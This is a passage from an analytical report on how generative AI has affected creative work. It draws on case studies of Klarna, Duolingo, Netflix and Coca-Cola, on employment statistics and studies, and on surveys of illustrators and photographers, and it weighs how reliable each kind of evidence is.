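Artists who use generators can benefit from the same increase in volume. On DeviantArt, Lin found that established artists who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 per cent more work. In the Amazon sample, 385 authors kept publishing novels with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them released more books a month than before.

Zhou and Lee found in an earlier study that artists who adopted AI made more art but that their ideas became less novel on average. In a follow-up with Gu, they examined 31,076 digital artists on one platform from August 2021 to December 2023. They extracted the subject of each artwork as text to compare the artists' ideas rather than the generators' drawing styles. A work counted as novel if its subject lay at the outer edge of all the subjects in its group that month. They then compared adopters with similar artists who did not use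 AI.

Artists who adopted AI contributed a larger number of novel works, but a smaller proportion of their output was novel. For example, an artist who used to make ten pictures a month, one of them novel, might now make forty, two of them novel. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with AI improved artists' ideas, apart from the effect of making more attempts.

The gains appeared only after the October 2022 release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which artists could adapt to their own subjects, and not when the first image generators came out. At first a few adopters produced most of the additional novel work, but others later caught up. The top 10 per cent of adopters saw their share of the group's novel works fall from nearly 35 per cent before AI to about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. Among artists who did not adopt AI, the share of the top 10 per cent stayed above 30 per cent throughout.

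Adopting AI therefore seems to have helped many artists explore more ideas, although a picture with a novel subject isn't necessarily good, and the study didn't measure income. Nor does it show that artists who lost attention on Pixiv could recover it by using AI. Even if they all quadrupled their output, viewers would have no more time to look at it.

### Limits on submissions and uploads

Large volumes of generated work cause a different problem for editors and platforms that screen work before publishing it. The American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023 after a surge of machine-written stories, and reopened the following month. Editors have to read submissions, which takes far longer than generating them. If an editor needed only three minutes to reject each story, 500 generated ones would take 25 hours that she could otherwise spend on human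 writers' work.

Platforms that receive more work than anyone could look through have limited uploads. Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads of AI work in May 2023 and changed how viewers could filter it. In September 2023, Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three books a day. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel describe a daily limit as still in force.

Amazon's limit of three books a day per account, or 1,095 a year, is too high to prevent crowding. An author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year, could have published them all from one account using less than a fifth of its annual limit. About 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could produce all the e-books that appeared on Amazon in late 2025, when there were 300,000 a month. Monthly releases roughly doubled in the two years after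 Amazon introduced the limit.

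## Company reports of time saved and work cut

Freelance marketplace data can show that a client stopped posting jobs, but not what the client did with the money. Klarna, Duolingo, Netflix and Coca-Cola have said more about this, describing how they used generative AI in creative production, usually with a claim about how much faster it was.

### More pictures at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made more than 1,000 marketing images with Midjourney, DALL-E and Firefly in the first three months of 2024. The time to develop an image fell from six weeks to seven days, according to a company announcement carried by Finextra. Because the seven days include checks for brand consistency, quality and legal compliance, the sixfold gain approximates the gain in turnaround time. Generating an image took a minute or two at most, so nearly all of the seven days went on other work.

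Klarna reported saving $6 million on image production, apparently an annual rate, since it saved $1.5 million in the first quarter. It also cut its spending on outside marketing suppliers, including translators, production companies and social media agencies, by 25 per cent, or $4 million a year. This implies it still spent about $12 million a year on them.

Klarna used the savings partly to make more pictures. ThePrint reported that it began updating the images in its app and on its website every week, with new ones for occasions such as Valentine's Day and Mother's Day. Its marketing chief, David Sandström, said that bespoke pictures for these occasions would once have been very costly, and that Klarna no longer needed stock imagery. Cost is a more plausible obstacle than time, because companies know these dates well in advance. Digiday reported that Klarna was also putting the savings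 into areas including paid media, such as advertising space.

Sandström said in Tech.eu's *I don’t think we are going to see AI-produced Super Bowl ads* (2024) that by September 2024 Klarna was making most of its smaller retail campaigns almost entirely with AI. People still made the big campaigns featuring celebrities such as Paris Hilton. AI had also replaced sketches of visual ideas, which had been costing Klarna hundreds of thousands of dollars. Illustrators often draw such sketches, so AI probably replaced illustrators' work even where people made the final advertisement.

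A year later he sounded more cautious. In Deloitte Digital's *The secret to Klarna's AI advantage* (2025), he said AI was not yet "fully production ready", although it had greatly shortened the first 80 per cent of almost every project. He sometimes makes a rough film with a video generator and gives it to professionals to finish. The illustration agency Dutch Uncle hopes for a similar division of labour, but at Klarna the professionals seem to have lost paid work on the early stages.

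Klarna's best-known retreat from AI was in customer service, not marketing. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that in 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said this automation "went too far", and that the company started recruiting human agents again.

### More courses at Duolingo

The language-learning company Duolingo (2025) announced that it had created 148 courses in less than a year, after taking about 12 years to develop its first 100. Its yearly output rose roughly eighteenfold, from about eight courses to at least 148.

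Duolingo's faster course production was only partly due to AI. Its staff also began building one base course and adapting it for speakers of dozens of languages. A Japanese course for Tamil speakers can therefore share material with one for German speakers, which would have saved a great deal of time even without AI. Also, most of the new courses are for beginners. The company did not say how much of the gain came from AI and how much from reusing lessons.

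Duolingo used the time AI saved to produce more material. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote in a memo quoted by Willison (2025) that without AI the company would need decades to produce enough. But he also wrote that Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle", and that teams would get new staff only if they could not automate more of their work.

After severe criticism, von Ahn said in May that Duolingo was "continuing to hire", and in August that it had never laid off any full-time employees and did not plan to (Fortune, 2025). According to Tech.co's *Duolingo CEO Now Stating AI Won’t Replace Full Time Employees*, the company was hiring at the same speed as before, and von Ahn expected each person to accomplish more.

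These reassurances are compatible with the memo, because Duolingo could keep every full-time employee and still stop buying lessons from contractors.

### An extra scene at Netflix

Netflix's Argentine science fiction series *El Eternauta*, released in April 2025, includes a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, which the show's creators made with Netflix's Eyeline Studios. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said generative AI helped them finish the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional effects tools, and that a show with that budget could not otherwise have afforded it, IBC reported. Film Stories puts the series' budget at $15 million.

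The tenfold figure depends on an estimate, because nobody made the sequence both with and without AI. Whether anyone lost work is also unclear. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* describes the creators as using AI instead of hiring a studio of visual effects artists. If Sarandos is right about the budget, no studio would have been hired for the scene, so AI took no work from anyone. But without AI, the producers might have paid a studio for something cheaper, such as a shot of the rubble after the collapse, in which case an effects studio did lose a small job.

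Here too, the executive said cost would have made the scene impossible. With an unlimited budget, a producer could have started the effects earlier or hired a larger team.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas films

In 2024 Coca-Cola had three studios use AI to remake its 1995 Christmas advertisement. One of them, Silverside AI, started in June for a release in November, according to Marketing Brew (2024). The studio generated tens of thousands of frames. It showed few people because the tools could not reliably make them look realistic.

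Coca-Cola released another AI version of its Christmas ad in 2025. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* reports that, according to the company's making-of video, five AI specialists worked through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. If the average clip lasted five seconds, watching them all once would take about 97 hours, or about 19 hours per specialist if they split the clips equally.

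According to Dataconomy, Coca-Cola said those five were part of a team of about 100, roughly as many people as worked on its earlier holiday films without AI. Each person might have spent fewer days on this film, though, and Coca-Cola would not disclose its cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much labour or money the company saved.

The share of online conversations that were positive fell from 23.8 per cent before Coca-Cola's 2025 film to 10.2 per cent afterwards, according to figures from the media monitoring firm CARMA in Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions*. The negative share barely changed, rising from 31.4 to 32 per cent, so the film seems to have reduced enthusiasm for Coca-Cola without provoking much extra hostility.

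People who comment online may also differ from people who buy Coca-Cola. A company executive told Food Dive that the advertisement had "scored off the charts" with consumers. eWeek's *Coca-Cola Gets Into AI-Generated Spirit With Holiday Ads* reports that the research firm System1 found a positive emotional response to the 2024 campaign.

In November 2026, Coca-Cola launched an American Christmas campaign without an AI film. WPP, led by its agency Ogilvy, created the new advertisement. *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (Reason Why, 2026) attributes the decision to the public's lukewarm reception of the earlier AI films, and *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) also links it to the backlash. The motive is the journalists' interpretation, since Coca-Cola's announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), does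 not mention AI.

The company has not given up AI advertising altogether. Its Fanta brand ran an AI-made Halloween advertisement that October, which Foley (2026) criticised in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*. In Italy, the company was still using "Holidays Are Coming", according to Engage's *Coca-Cola accende il Natale con lo spot “Holidays Are Coming”* (2026). The filmed original and the AI remakes share that title.

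AI tools were no slower in 2026 than in 2025. If the journalists are right about the motive, Coca-Cola replaced a fast AI method with a human agency because of the public's reaction to the AI work.

### What agencies lose when they stop hiring juniors

D&AD, a non-profit organisation that runs awards for design and advertising, has looked at the drawbacks of working faster. The research, sponsored by Shutterstock Studios, included conversations with 197 creative leaders in 30 countries and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries (D&AD, 2026). The conversations took 82 hours in total, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, or an average of 25 minutes each.

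The report's main concern is how juniors are trained. According to Media Marketing's (2026) account of the findings, juniors have long learned to tell an adequate solution from a really good idea by doing first drafts, research and mock-ups. AI now does much of this work. The report argues that "the repetition was the curriculum" and recommends redesigning junior jobs to teach critique and taste more directly.

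Agencies have reason to neglect this problem even if they all agree it is serious. An agency pays to train a junior designer but may lose her to a rival once she becomes good. Each agency would do best to let AI make the mock-ups and hire experienced designers from elsewhere, but this stops working when every agency does it, because none of them is training new designers.

Creative Boom cites figures from the IPA, the British advertising agencies' trade body. People aged 25 and under make up 11.8 per cent of staff at its member agencies, down from 17.4 per cent three years earlier. D&AD also blames mergers and cost-cutting for lost jobs. Only 8 per cent of British agencies directly blame AI for reducing their headcount.

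The awards data suggest that using AI to generate finished material has been less successful than using it in a supporting role. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* reports that 27.6 per cent of entries in 2026 declared some use of AI. Of these entries, 56.2 per cent used generative AI, but only 44.7 per cent of the winners among them did. Entries with generative AI were therefore about 37 per cent less likely to win than entries that used only other kinds of AI. However, the two groups may have competed in different categories, and some entrants may not have declared their use of AI.

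D&AD also reports that 70 per cent of agencies have not changed what they charge, although AI has made their work faster, and that clients have received the benefit. These two claims seem contradictory, because an agency that does the same job in less time for the same fee should keep the saving.

This may be because many agencies bill by the hour. If an agency charges £100 an hour and AI cuts a job from 40 hours to 24, the client's bill falls from £4,000 to £2,400. With a fixed fee of £4,000, the agency would keep the £1,600 difference. Creative Bloq says the most successful agencies now charge for decisions and intellectual property rather than delivery, which would let them keep more of the saving.

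### Which results companies publish

In each of these cases, a company used AI to complete a particular task to a standard it was willing to publish, and in some the work went faster. This is useful evidence because the companies put their names on the results, whereas the professionals who graded GDPval's tasks risked nothing by approving a draft. At Klarna, the images also had to pass a legal check. But a company may publish AI-made work once and then decide not to do so again, as Coca-Cola apparently did in the United States.

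The cases are much weaker evidence about the typical gain, because companies choose which results to announce. Suppose 100 companies try image generators on projects of equal length. Ten finish in a sixth of the time (an 83 per cent saving), 50 save 20 per cent and 40 save nothing. The average saving is 18 per cent, but if only the ten most successful companies publish their figures, readers will see 83 per cent.

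Klarna had particular reasons to look efficient. It began 2023 with steep losses, and by early 2024 it was reportedly considering a stock market flotation (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he wanted to be its "favorite guinea pig". Marketing Week's *AI 'efficiencies' boost Klarna profits and marketing frequency* reports that in August 2024, while preparing to go public, Klarna credited AI with reducing its headcount and marketing costs.

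Klarna's employees also had an incentive to emphasise AI's role in savings. Sandström told Deloitte Digital that he did not think Siemiatkowski would publicly celebrate anything that did not involve AI, and that people want public recognition. The company also measures how much its staff use AI. A manager who saved money by renegotiating a contract and by using Midjourney would have good reason to emphasise Midjourney.

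Companies can also have an incentive to play down the work they have cut. After customers criticised Duolingo's memo, the company stood to gain by stressing how many people it still employed. Coca-Cola also faced complaints about cutting creative jobs, and its figure of 100 people helped it answer them. Even if all the figures are accurate, they could give very different impressions. A reader who hears only about the five specialists would probably think AI had replaced most of the production team, while one who hears only about the 100 might think nobody had lost any work.

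### Job cuts that companies attribute to AI

Klarna attributed 37 per cent of its marketing savings to AI, or about $10 million a year, which implies that about $17 million a year came from other causes. The 37 per cent is a share of the savings, but it is easy to misread as a 37 per cent cut in costs.

Such claims are harder to check when a company announces redundancies. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the firm had linked more than 180,000 cuts since May 2023 to AI, about 112,000 of them in 2026, but calls the evidence patchy. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) similarly reports that labour data do not support the claims. These totals cover every industry, so probably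 few of the jobs were in illustration, writing or design.

More than 90 per cent of executives surveyed said that AI had had no effect on employment, and almost as many said it had not affected labour productivity, according to Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs anyway. The survey results do not necessarily conflict with a count of 100,000 job cuts, since 50 large employers could each cut 2,000 jobs while most companies cut none.

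A company that cuts jobs because it hired too many people or its sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. But the cause can be hard to identify even when the company is honest. Suppose an advertising agency loses its biggest client and dismisses two of its six designers. The remaining four use AI to do work that would otherwise have needed five. Losing the client prompted the cuts, but without AI the agency could have dismissed only one designer.

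Agencies can also understate the effect of AI. If a junior designer resigns and her art director starts generating the mock-ups she used to make, the agency may never advertise her job. Because it dismissed no one, it could truthfully report in a survey that AI has led to no redundancies.

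## Payroll records and official employment statistics

Payroll records and government statistics can capture job losses that employers may never announce, such as when a design agency leaves a junior post empty. They also cover people who have never used a freelance marketplace, so they can help show whether the falls in writing and design work on those sites extend to the wider professions.

### The 200,000 missing jobs

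American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in about four years, roughly 50,000 of them in the latest year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, published this analysis of government data in September. The shrinking industries include film, sound recording, publishing, broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Politano found similarly long and severe losses only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there was no general recession this time.

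*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) covered the analysis for the website Futurism two days later. Politano was more careful, writing that it is extremely difficult to prove how many of the jobs AI took. His figures describe industries rather than occupations, so they include an accountant at a film studio but not a copywriter at a bank or a self-employed illustrator.

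Nearly half the job losses were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in written publishing. About 30,000 were in all other industries, including graphic design and broadcasting. Most of the losses were in two industries that had serious problems of their own.

### Streaming, strikes and newspapers

Employment in American film and video production reached a high of 289,000 in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*, and has recently been about 100,000 lower. ChatGPT came out the next month, so any count of film jobs lost since its release starts near that high.

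*Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College of Art and Design in Los Angeles, attributes the end of the boom to budget cuts by streaming services. The services had raced to make new programmes and lost heavily because subscriptions did not cover the cost. Higher interest rates probably made those losses harder to finance. Axios (2026) also cites company mergers and the movement of production out of the United States.

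The bureau also points to several strikes since 2023. Strikes can explain a sudden drop in employment, but people normally return to work when a strike ends, so strikes are a weaker explanation for jobs still missing in 2026.

AI is unlikely to have caused much of the early fall in film jobs, because even in 2024 the studios that made Coca-Cola's Christmas film could not reliably generate realistic people. AI may have contributed more since then. Politano notes that viewers are spending more time on user-made videos, some of which are made with AI.

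Publishing was shrinking long before generative AI. American newspapers cut newsroom jobs by 57 per cent between 2008 and 2020, from about 71,000 to 31,000, according to the Pew Research Center. The average fall was nearly 7 per cent a year, or about a quarter every four years. News sites without a print edition added about 10,600 newsroom jobs over the same period, offsetting only about a quarter of the loss.

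AI can also eliminate journalists' jobs by reducing visits to the websites that employ them, rather than by producing articles faster than they do. TheWrap's *Entertainment and Media Layoffs Up 18% With Over 17,000 Jobs Slashed* describes how websites that relied on visitors from search engines have struggled, and some of these sites have closed. If readers get their answers from a chatbot instead of visiting a site, the site earns less from advertising and can afford fewer writers.

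Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. But theatres and museums were probably still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so they had room to grow regardless of AI. Budget cuts at streaming services and the decline of print would also hurt only digital and media jobs. His argument is stronger for graphic design and broadcasting, where the recent losses followed a fairly calm period.

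Advertising, which employs many designers and copywriters, has shrunk more slowly. American jobs in advertising, public relations and related services fell 1.4 per cent in the year to August 2026, from 482,900 to 476,000, according to EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026). EMARKETER says AI's effect on that figure is unclear.

### A test in California

Otis College argues that AI is not responsible for the job losses in California's creative economy. The state had 848,000 creative jobs in late 2022 and has since lost about 114,000, or 14 per cent. Otis also counts industries such as fashion, so these losses are not simply California's share of Politano's total.

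The college found that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI had grown faster than the rest of the state's economy. The number of jobs for writers and artists had risen since ChatGPT's release, while the number for actors and dancers, whose work is harder for AI to do, had fallen. This is good evidence against a mass departure from writing and art in California by 2025. It is weaker evidence about how much work each person had, since a writer who loses half her assignments may still count as one writer.

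Otis also used a method called shift-share analysis to divide the job losses into parts. California would have lost half as many jobs if each creative industry there had followed the national trend. The other half of the loss, about 57,000 jobs, was specific to California. Otis found that California had not fallen furthest behind the rest of the country in the industries most exposed to AI.

That check can detect an effect of AI only if AI affected California more than other states. If publishers nationwide replaced a tenth of their writers, the lost jobs would be part of the national trend for publishing, and the check would not detect them. Otis therefore has a reasonable case that high costs and the streaming cuts explain much of California's decline, but it has not ruled out AI as a cause of the part that matches the national trend.

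In a Census Bureau survey that Otis cites, 46 per cent of publishers and 43 per cent of film and sound companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 20 per cent of all businesses. But several production studios told Otis that they used it mainly for office tasks such as email and billing, so these figures are weak evidence of how many creative jobs AI has replaced.

### Artists' pay and working hours

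Statistics on occupations track creative workers more directly than statistics on industries. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares artistic occupations that language models could affect greatly with those they could affect only slightly. It uses 2017–2024 data from a government survey of employers and from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which surveys households and so includes the self-employed.

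He ranked the occupations with an index that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or help with. In an article for the polling company Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he gives these scores:

| Occupation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
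| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Makridis found no general collapse in earnings. In the employer survey, pay grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations than in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the household survey, the more exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but part of that gain had disappeared by 2024. The evidence on employment was mixed, with weaker growth in some exposed occupations in 2023.

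Working time changed more clearly. The more exposed artists' hours rose from 2022 and stayed high through 2024. They may have had more work, or they may have had to do more for the same money. If an artist who earns $50,000 a year works 2,100 hours instead of 2,000 for the same income, her hourly pay falls by nearly 5 per cent, but her annual earnings would show no loss. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so it cannot explain much of that year's rise in hours.

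The comparison also has weaknesses. Actors are among the least exposed artists, and their 2023 strike cut their incomes, which would make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The index measures what language models can do, so it may understate the threat that image generators pose to illustrators. And if AI reduced all artists' incomes by the same amount, comparing groups of artists would not reveal it.

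Makridis says his results are consistent with cautious optimism but warns that they come from the early days of generative AI, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

### Young employees in exposed jobs

More recent data come from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and finds no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's launch, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 per cent overall.

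Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The researchers describe this as a 19 per cent shortfall, meaning that employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

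Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. The shrinking share of young staff at British advertising agencies fits the same pattern.

But some of the gap may have another cause. The researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed.

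| Adjusted for | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education matters far more. When the researchers adjust for it, the gap halves, and what remains could plausibly be due to chance. Young graduates may have been having a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so the adjustment could also be removing part of AI's real effect.

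The timing is also uncertain. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) find that the deterioration began before ChatGPT's launch. On its *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their latest results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

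This research includes little about creative jobs. The 2025 version of the study included marketing and sales managers, whom the researchers placed in the second most exposed group, according to MarketingProfs. Employment of the youngest managers fell, but by considerably less than the nearly 20 per cent drop among young software developers (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Few people are marketing managers at 24, so this is a poor guide to the prospects of junior copywriters. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) places proofreaders among the most exposed workers, but exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do to a job.

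The sample is also a poor match for creative work. Only 3.4 per cent of it comes from the information sector, which includes publishing and film, and very few firms have fewer than ten employees. The main analysis keeps only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so a magazine that closed in 2024 would be excluded. The researchers report that the general pattern holds when they include firms that enter or leave the sample.

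### Danish employees who use chatbots

Both Makridis and Brynjolfsson's team compared jobs that AI could affect with jobs that it could not, without knowing which employers were using it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had that information for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalism and marketing, then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

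Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots had almost exactly the same changes in pay and hours as similar workers who did not. Their estimates ruled out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, even for people who used a chatbot every day.

One reason is that most users saved little time. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained staff, only 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. The larger savings in Noy and Zhang's experiment came from short tasks that suited ChatGPT. Another reason is that 85 per cent of the Danish users put at least some of the time they saved into other tasks. A journalist who saves half an hour on one article and spends it on the next has the same hours and salary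 as before.

Chatbots also created work. Marketing staff, for example, had to write prompts and refine the resulting copy. Across the 11 occupations, about 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or ensuring that its use was ethical and lawful.

The Danish records cast some doubt on whether AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment fell among young people in exposed occupations, but hiring and employment, including of young people, changed in the same way at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at other workplaces.

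Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not is inconclusive, because AI could also affect employment at firms that don't use it. For example, an advertising agency that adopts AI might keep all its juniors and win a client from a rival that does not use it, and the rival might then stop hiring. The same could happen if the client began writing its own advertisements with ChatGPT. In either case, AI would have reduced junior copywriter hiring at an agency that never used it, but a comparison of the two agencies would make AI look harmless or even good for employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem about studies of this kind, and add that firms that choose to adopt AI may already differ from the others.

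The March 2026 version of the Danish paper still uses pay records that end in December 2024, so it cannot show what has happened since. The 11 occupations it covers do not include illustrators or graphic designers.

### Losses that the statistics can miss

None of these studies contradicts the fall in freelance writing jobs on online marketplaces. The Danish study, the ADP data and the industry figures behind the 200,000 lost jobs all cover employees, but most American writers work for themselves. If a publisher kept all its staff but stopped commissioning newsletter pictures, the employee records would show no loss, even though several illustrators had lost a client.

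Makridis's household data include freelancers, but even a large loss of income on one website can have little effect on a whole occupation's income. If writers earn 5 per cent of their income through sites such as Upwork, and that part falls by 30 per cent, their total income falls by 1.5 per cent. Detecting a fall that small would require a more precise study than the Danish one.

Broad occupational categories dilute losses in any one occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups illustrators with painters and sculptors. If illustrators earned a fifth of the category's total income and lost 30 per cent of their earnings, while other incomes stayed the same, average earnings in the category would fall by only 6 per cent. Higher earnings among sculptors could offset that fall completely.

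Employment statistics are slow to show lost work. An illustrator who normally gets twenty commissions a year and now gets twelve has lost 40 per cent of her work, but she will still tell a survey that she is an illustrator. She may do so for years while living on savings or a partner's salary.

The average income of illustrators may rise when the lowest earners leave the trade. In a group of ten illustrators where eight earn $50,000 a year and two earn $20,000, the average is $44,000. If the two lowest earners lose their work to AI and leave the trade, the average for the remaining eight is $50,000. A researcher who looked only at average earnings would see a 14 per cent increase, though nobody had received a raise.

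## Surveys and interviews with creators

Surveys and interviews can record lost commissions that may not appear in official statistics, as well as changes that payroll and marketplace records miss. For example, an illustrator can report that a publisher who used to email her directly has stopped, or that a client now sends an AI picture and wants her to redraw it. But she often has to guess at a client's reasons, and people who have lost work are probably more likely to respond.

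### Lost commissions in illustration

In the latest survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators (AOI), published in autumn 2026, 46 per cent of the 549 illustrators who replied said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Beijing News (新京报) article based on a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller. More than half the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous twelve months.

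Of those who had lost work and could estimate what it cost them that year, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median estimated loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000.

*Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that AOI's 2025 survey found an average loss of £9,262 among those affected, though a few very large losses can pull an average far above the median. The article wrongly says that a third of illustrators had "five-figure losses". On the 2026 figures, about 11 per cent of respondents lost £10,000 or more, assuming that those who could not estimate their losses had lost similar amounts to those who could.

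The 46 per cent includes anyone who has ever lost a job to AI. An illustrator who lost one £80 drawing commission in 2023 counts the same as one who lost her main publisher, and both will still count in 2030. Within a fixed group of illustrators, the percentage cannot fall, so the rise since 2025 does not show that illustrators are losing work faster.

### Lost work and rising income

In both 2025 and 2026, 58 per cent of British photographers surveyed by the Association of Photographers said they had lost commissioned work to AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Although that share did not change, the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900. Respondents' income still rose by 10 per cent in a year while commissions fell, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

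Such large losses are hard to reconcile with rising income. If, for example, the average respondent's income rose from £40,000 to £44,000, and 58 per cent of respondents each lost £34,900 that year, the average loss across the whole group would be about £20,000. Without AI, their average income would have risen to about £64,000. Some photographers may have included losses from earlier years, or assumed that without AI they would have won every job they failed to get.

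The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) covers a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide by the directory Hire an Illustrator. Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but fell for part-timers. Part-timers may depend more on small jobs that clients can easily replace with AI, but they may also have chosen to work less.

### Who answers the surveys

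The Association of Illustrators (AOI) collected replies to its 2026 survey through an open link, which it asked people to share with illustrators, agents and graduates. In the invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, it listed reduced fees and shorter deadlines among the effects that some illustrators were already seeing, and said it would use the results in campaigning. AOI encouraged people to reply even if AI had not affected them, but those people had less reason to spend ten minutes on the form.

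A random sample of 549 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but self-selection can distort the results far more. If illustrators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply as the others, a true figure of 22 per cent would appear as 46 per cent. The same bias in 2025 would have turned a true 14 per cent into 32 per cent, so the true share would still have risen. But the bias may have changed, because AOI surveyed its own members in 2025 and opened the 2026 survey to illustrators across the country.

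The mix of respondents affects the result too. Of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of everyone else. The overall figure was 46 per cent, which implies that about 42 per cent of respondents considered themselves marginalised. If only 20 per cent had, the overall figure would have been 41 per cent.

Estimates of how many creators use AI can depend a lot on how a survey recruits its respondents. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), a sponsored article, describes a survey by Envato, which sells stock material and AI tools. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) reports on the design magazine Creative Boom's survey of its readers. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited most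 of their respondents through artists' social networks and checked that they were professionals.

| Survey | Respondents | Use AI in their work |
|---|---|---|
| Envato | 1,033 creatives in 103 countries and territories | 87% |
| Creative Boom | 882 creative professionals, mostly British and American | 86% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly North American and European | 15% |

The groups' different professions may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in who chose to respond. In the last survey, 99 per cent of the artists disliked generative AI, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to take part. An AI company's survey could easily attract people who like the technology.

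Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) advertises a survey of more than 150,000 working creatives, combined with data from Contra's own marketplace. Random error is small in a sample that large, but the respondents may still differ from creatives who have never used such a site. Contra also has a commercial interest in attracting freelancers and clients who see a future in AI-assisted work.

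Creative Boom's survey measures designers' attitudes better than their losses. Of its respondents, 10 per cent thought AI's overall effect on the industry was positive, 58 per cent called it mixed and 28 per cent negative. People can use a tool every day and still believe it harms their trade, so high adoption is poor evidence that designers have benefited.

### Novelists who lose their other work

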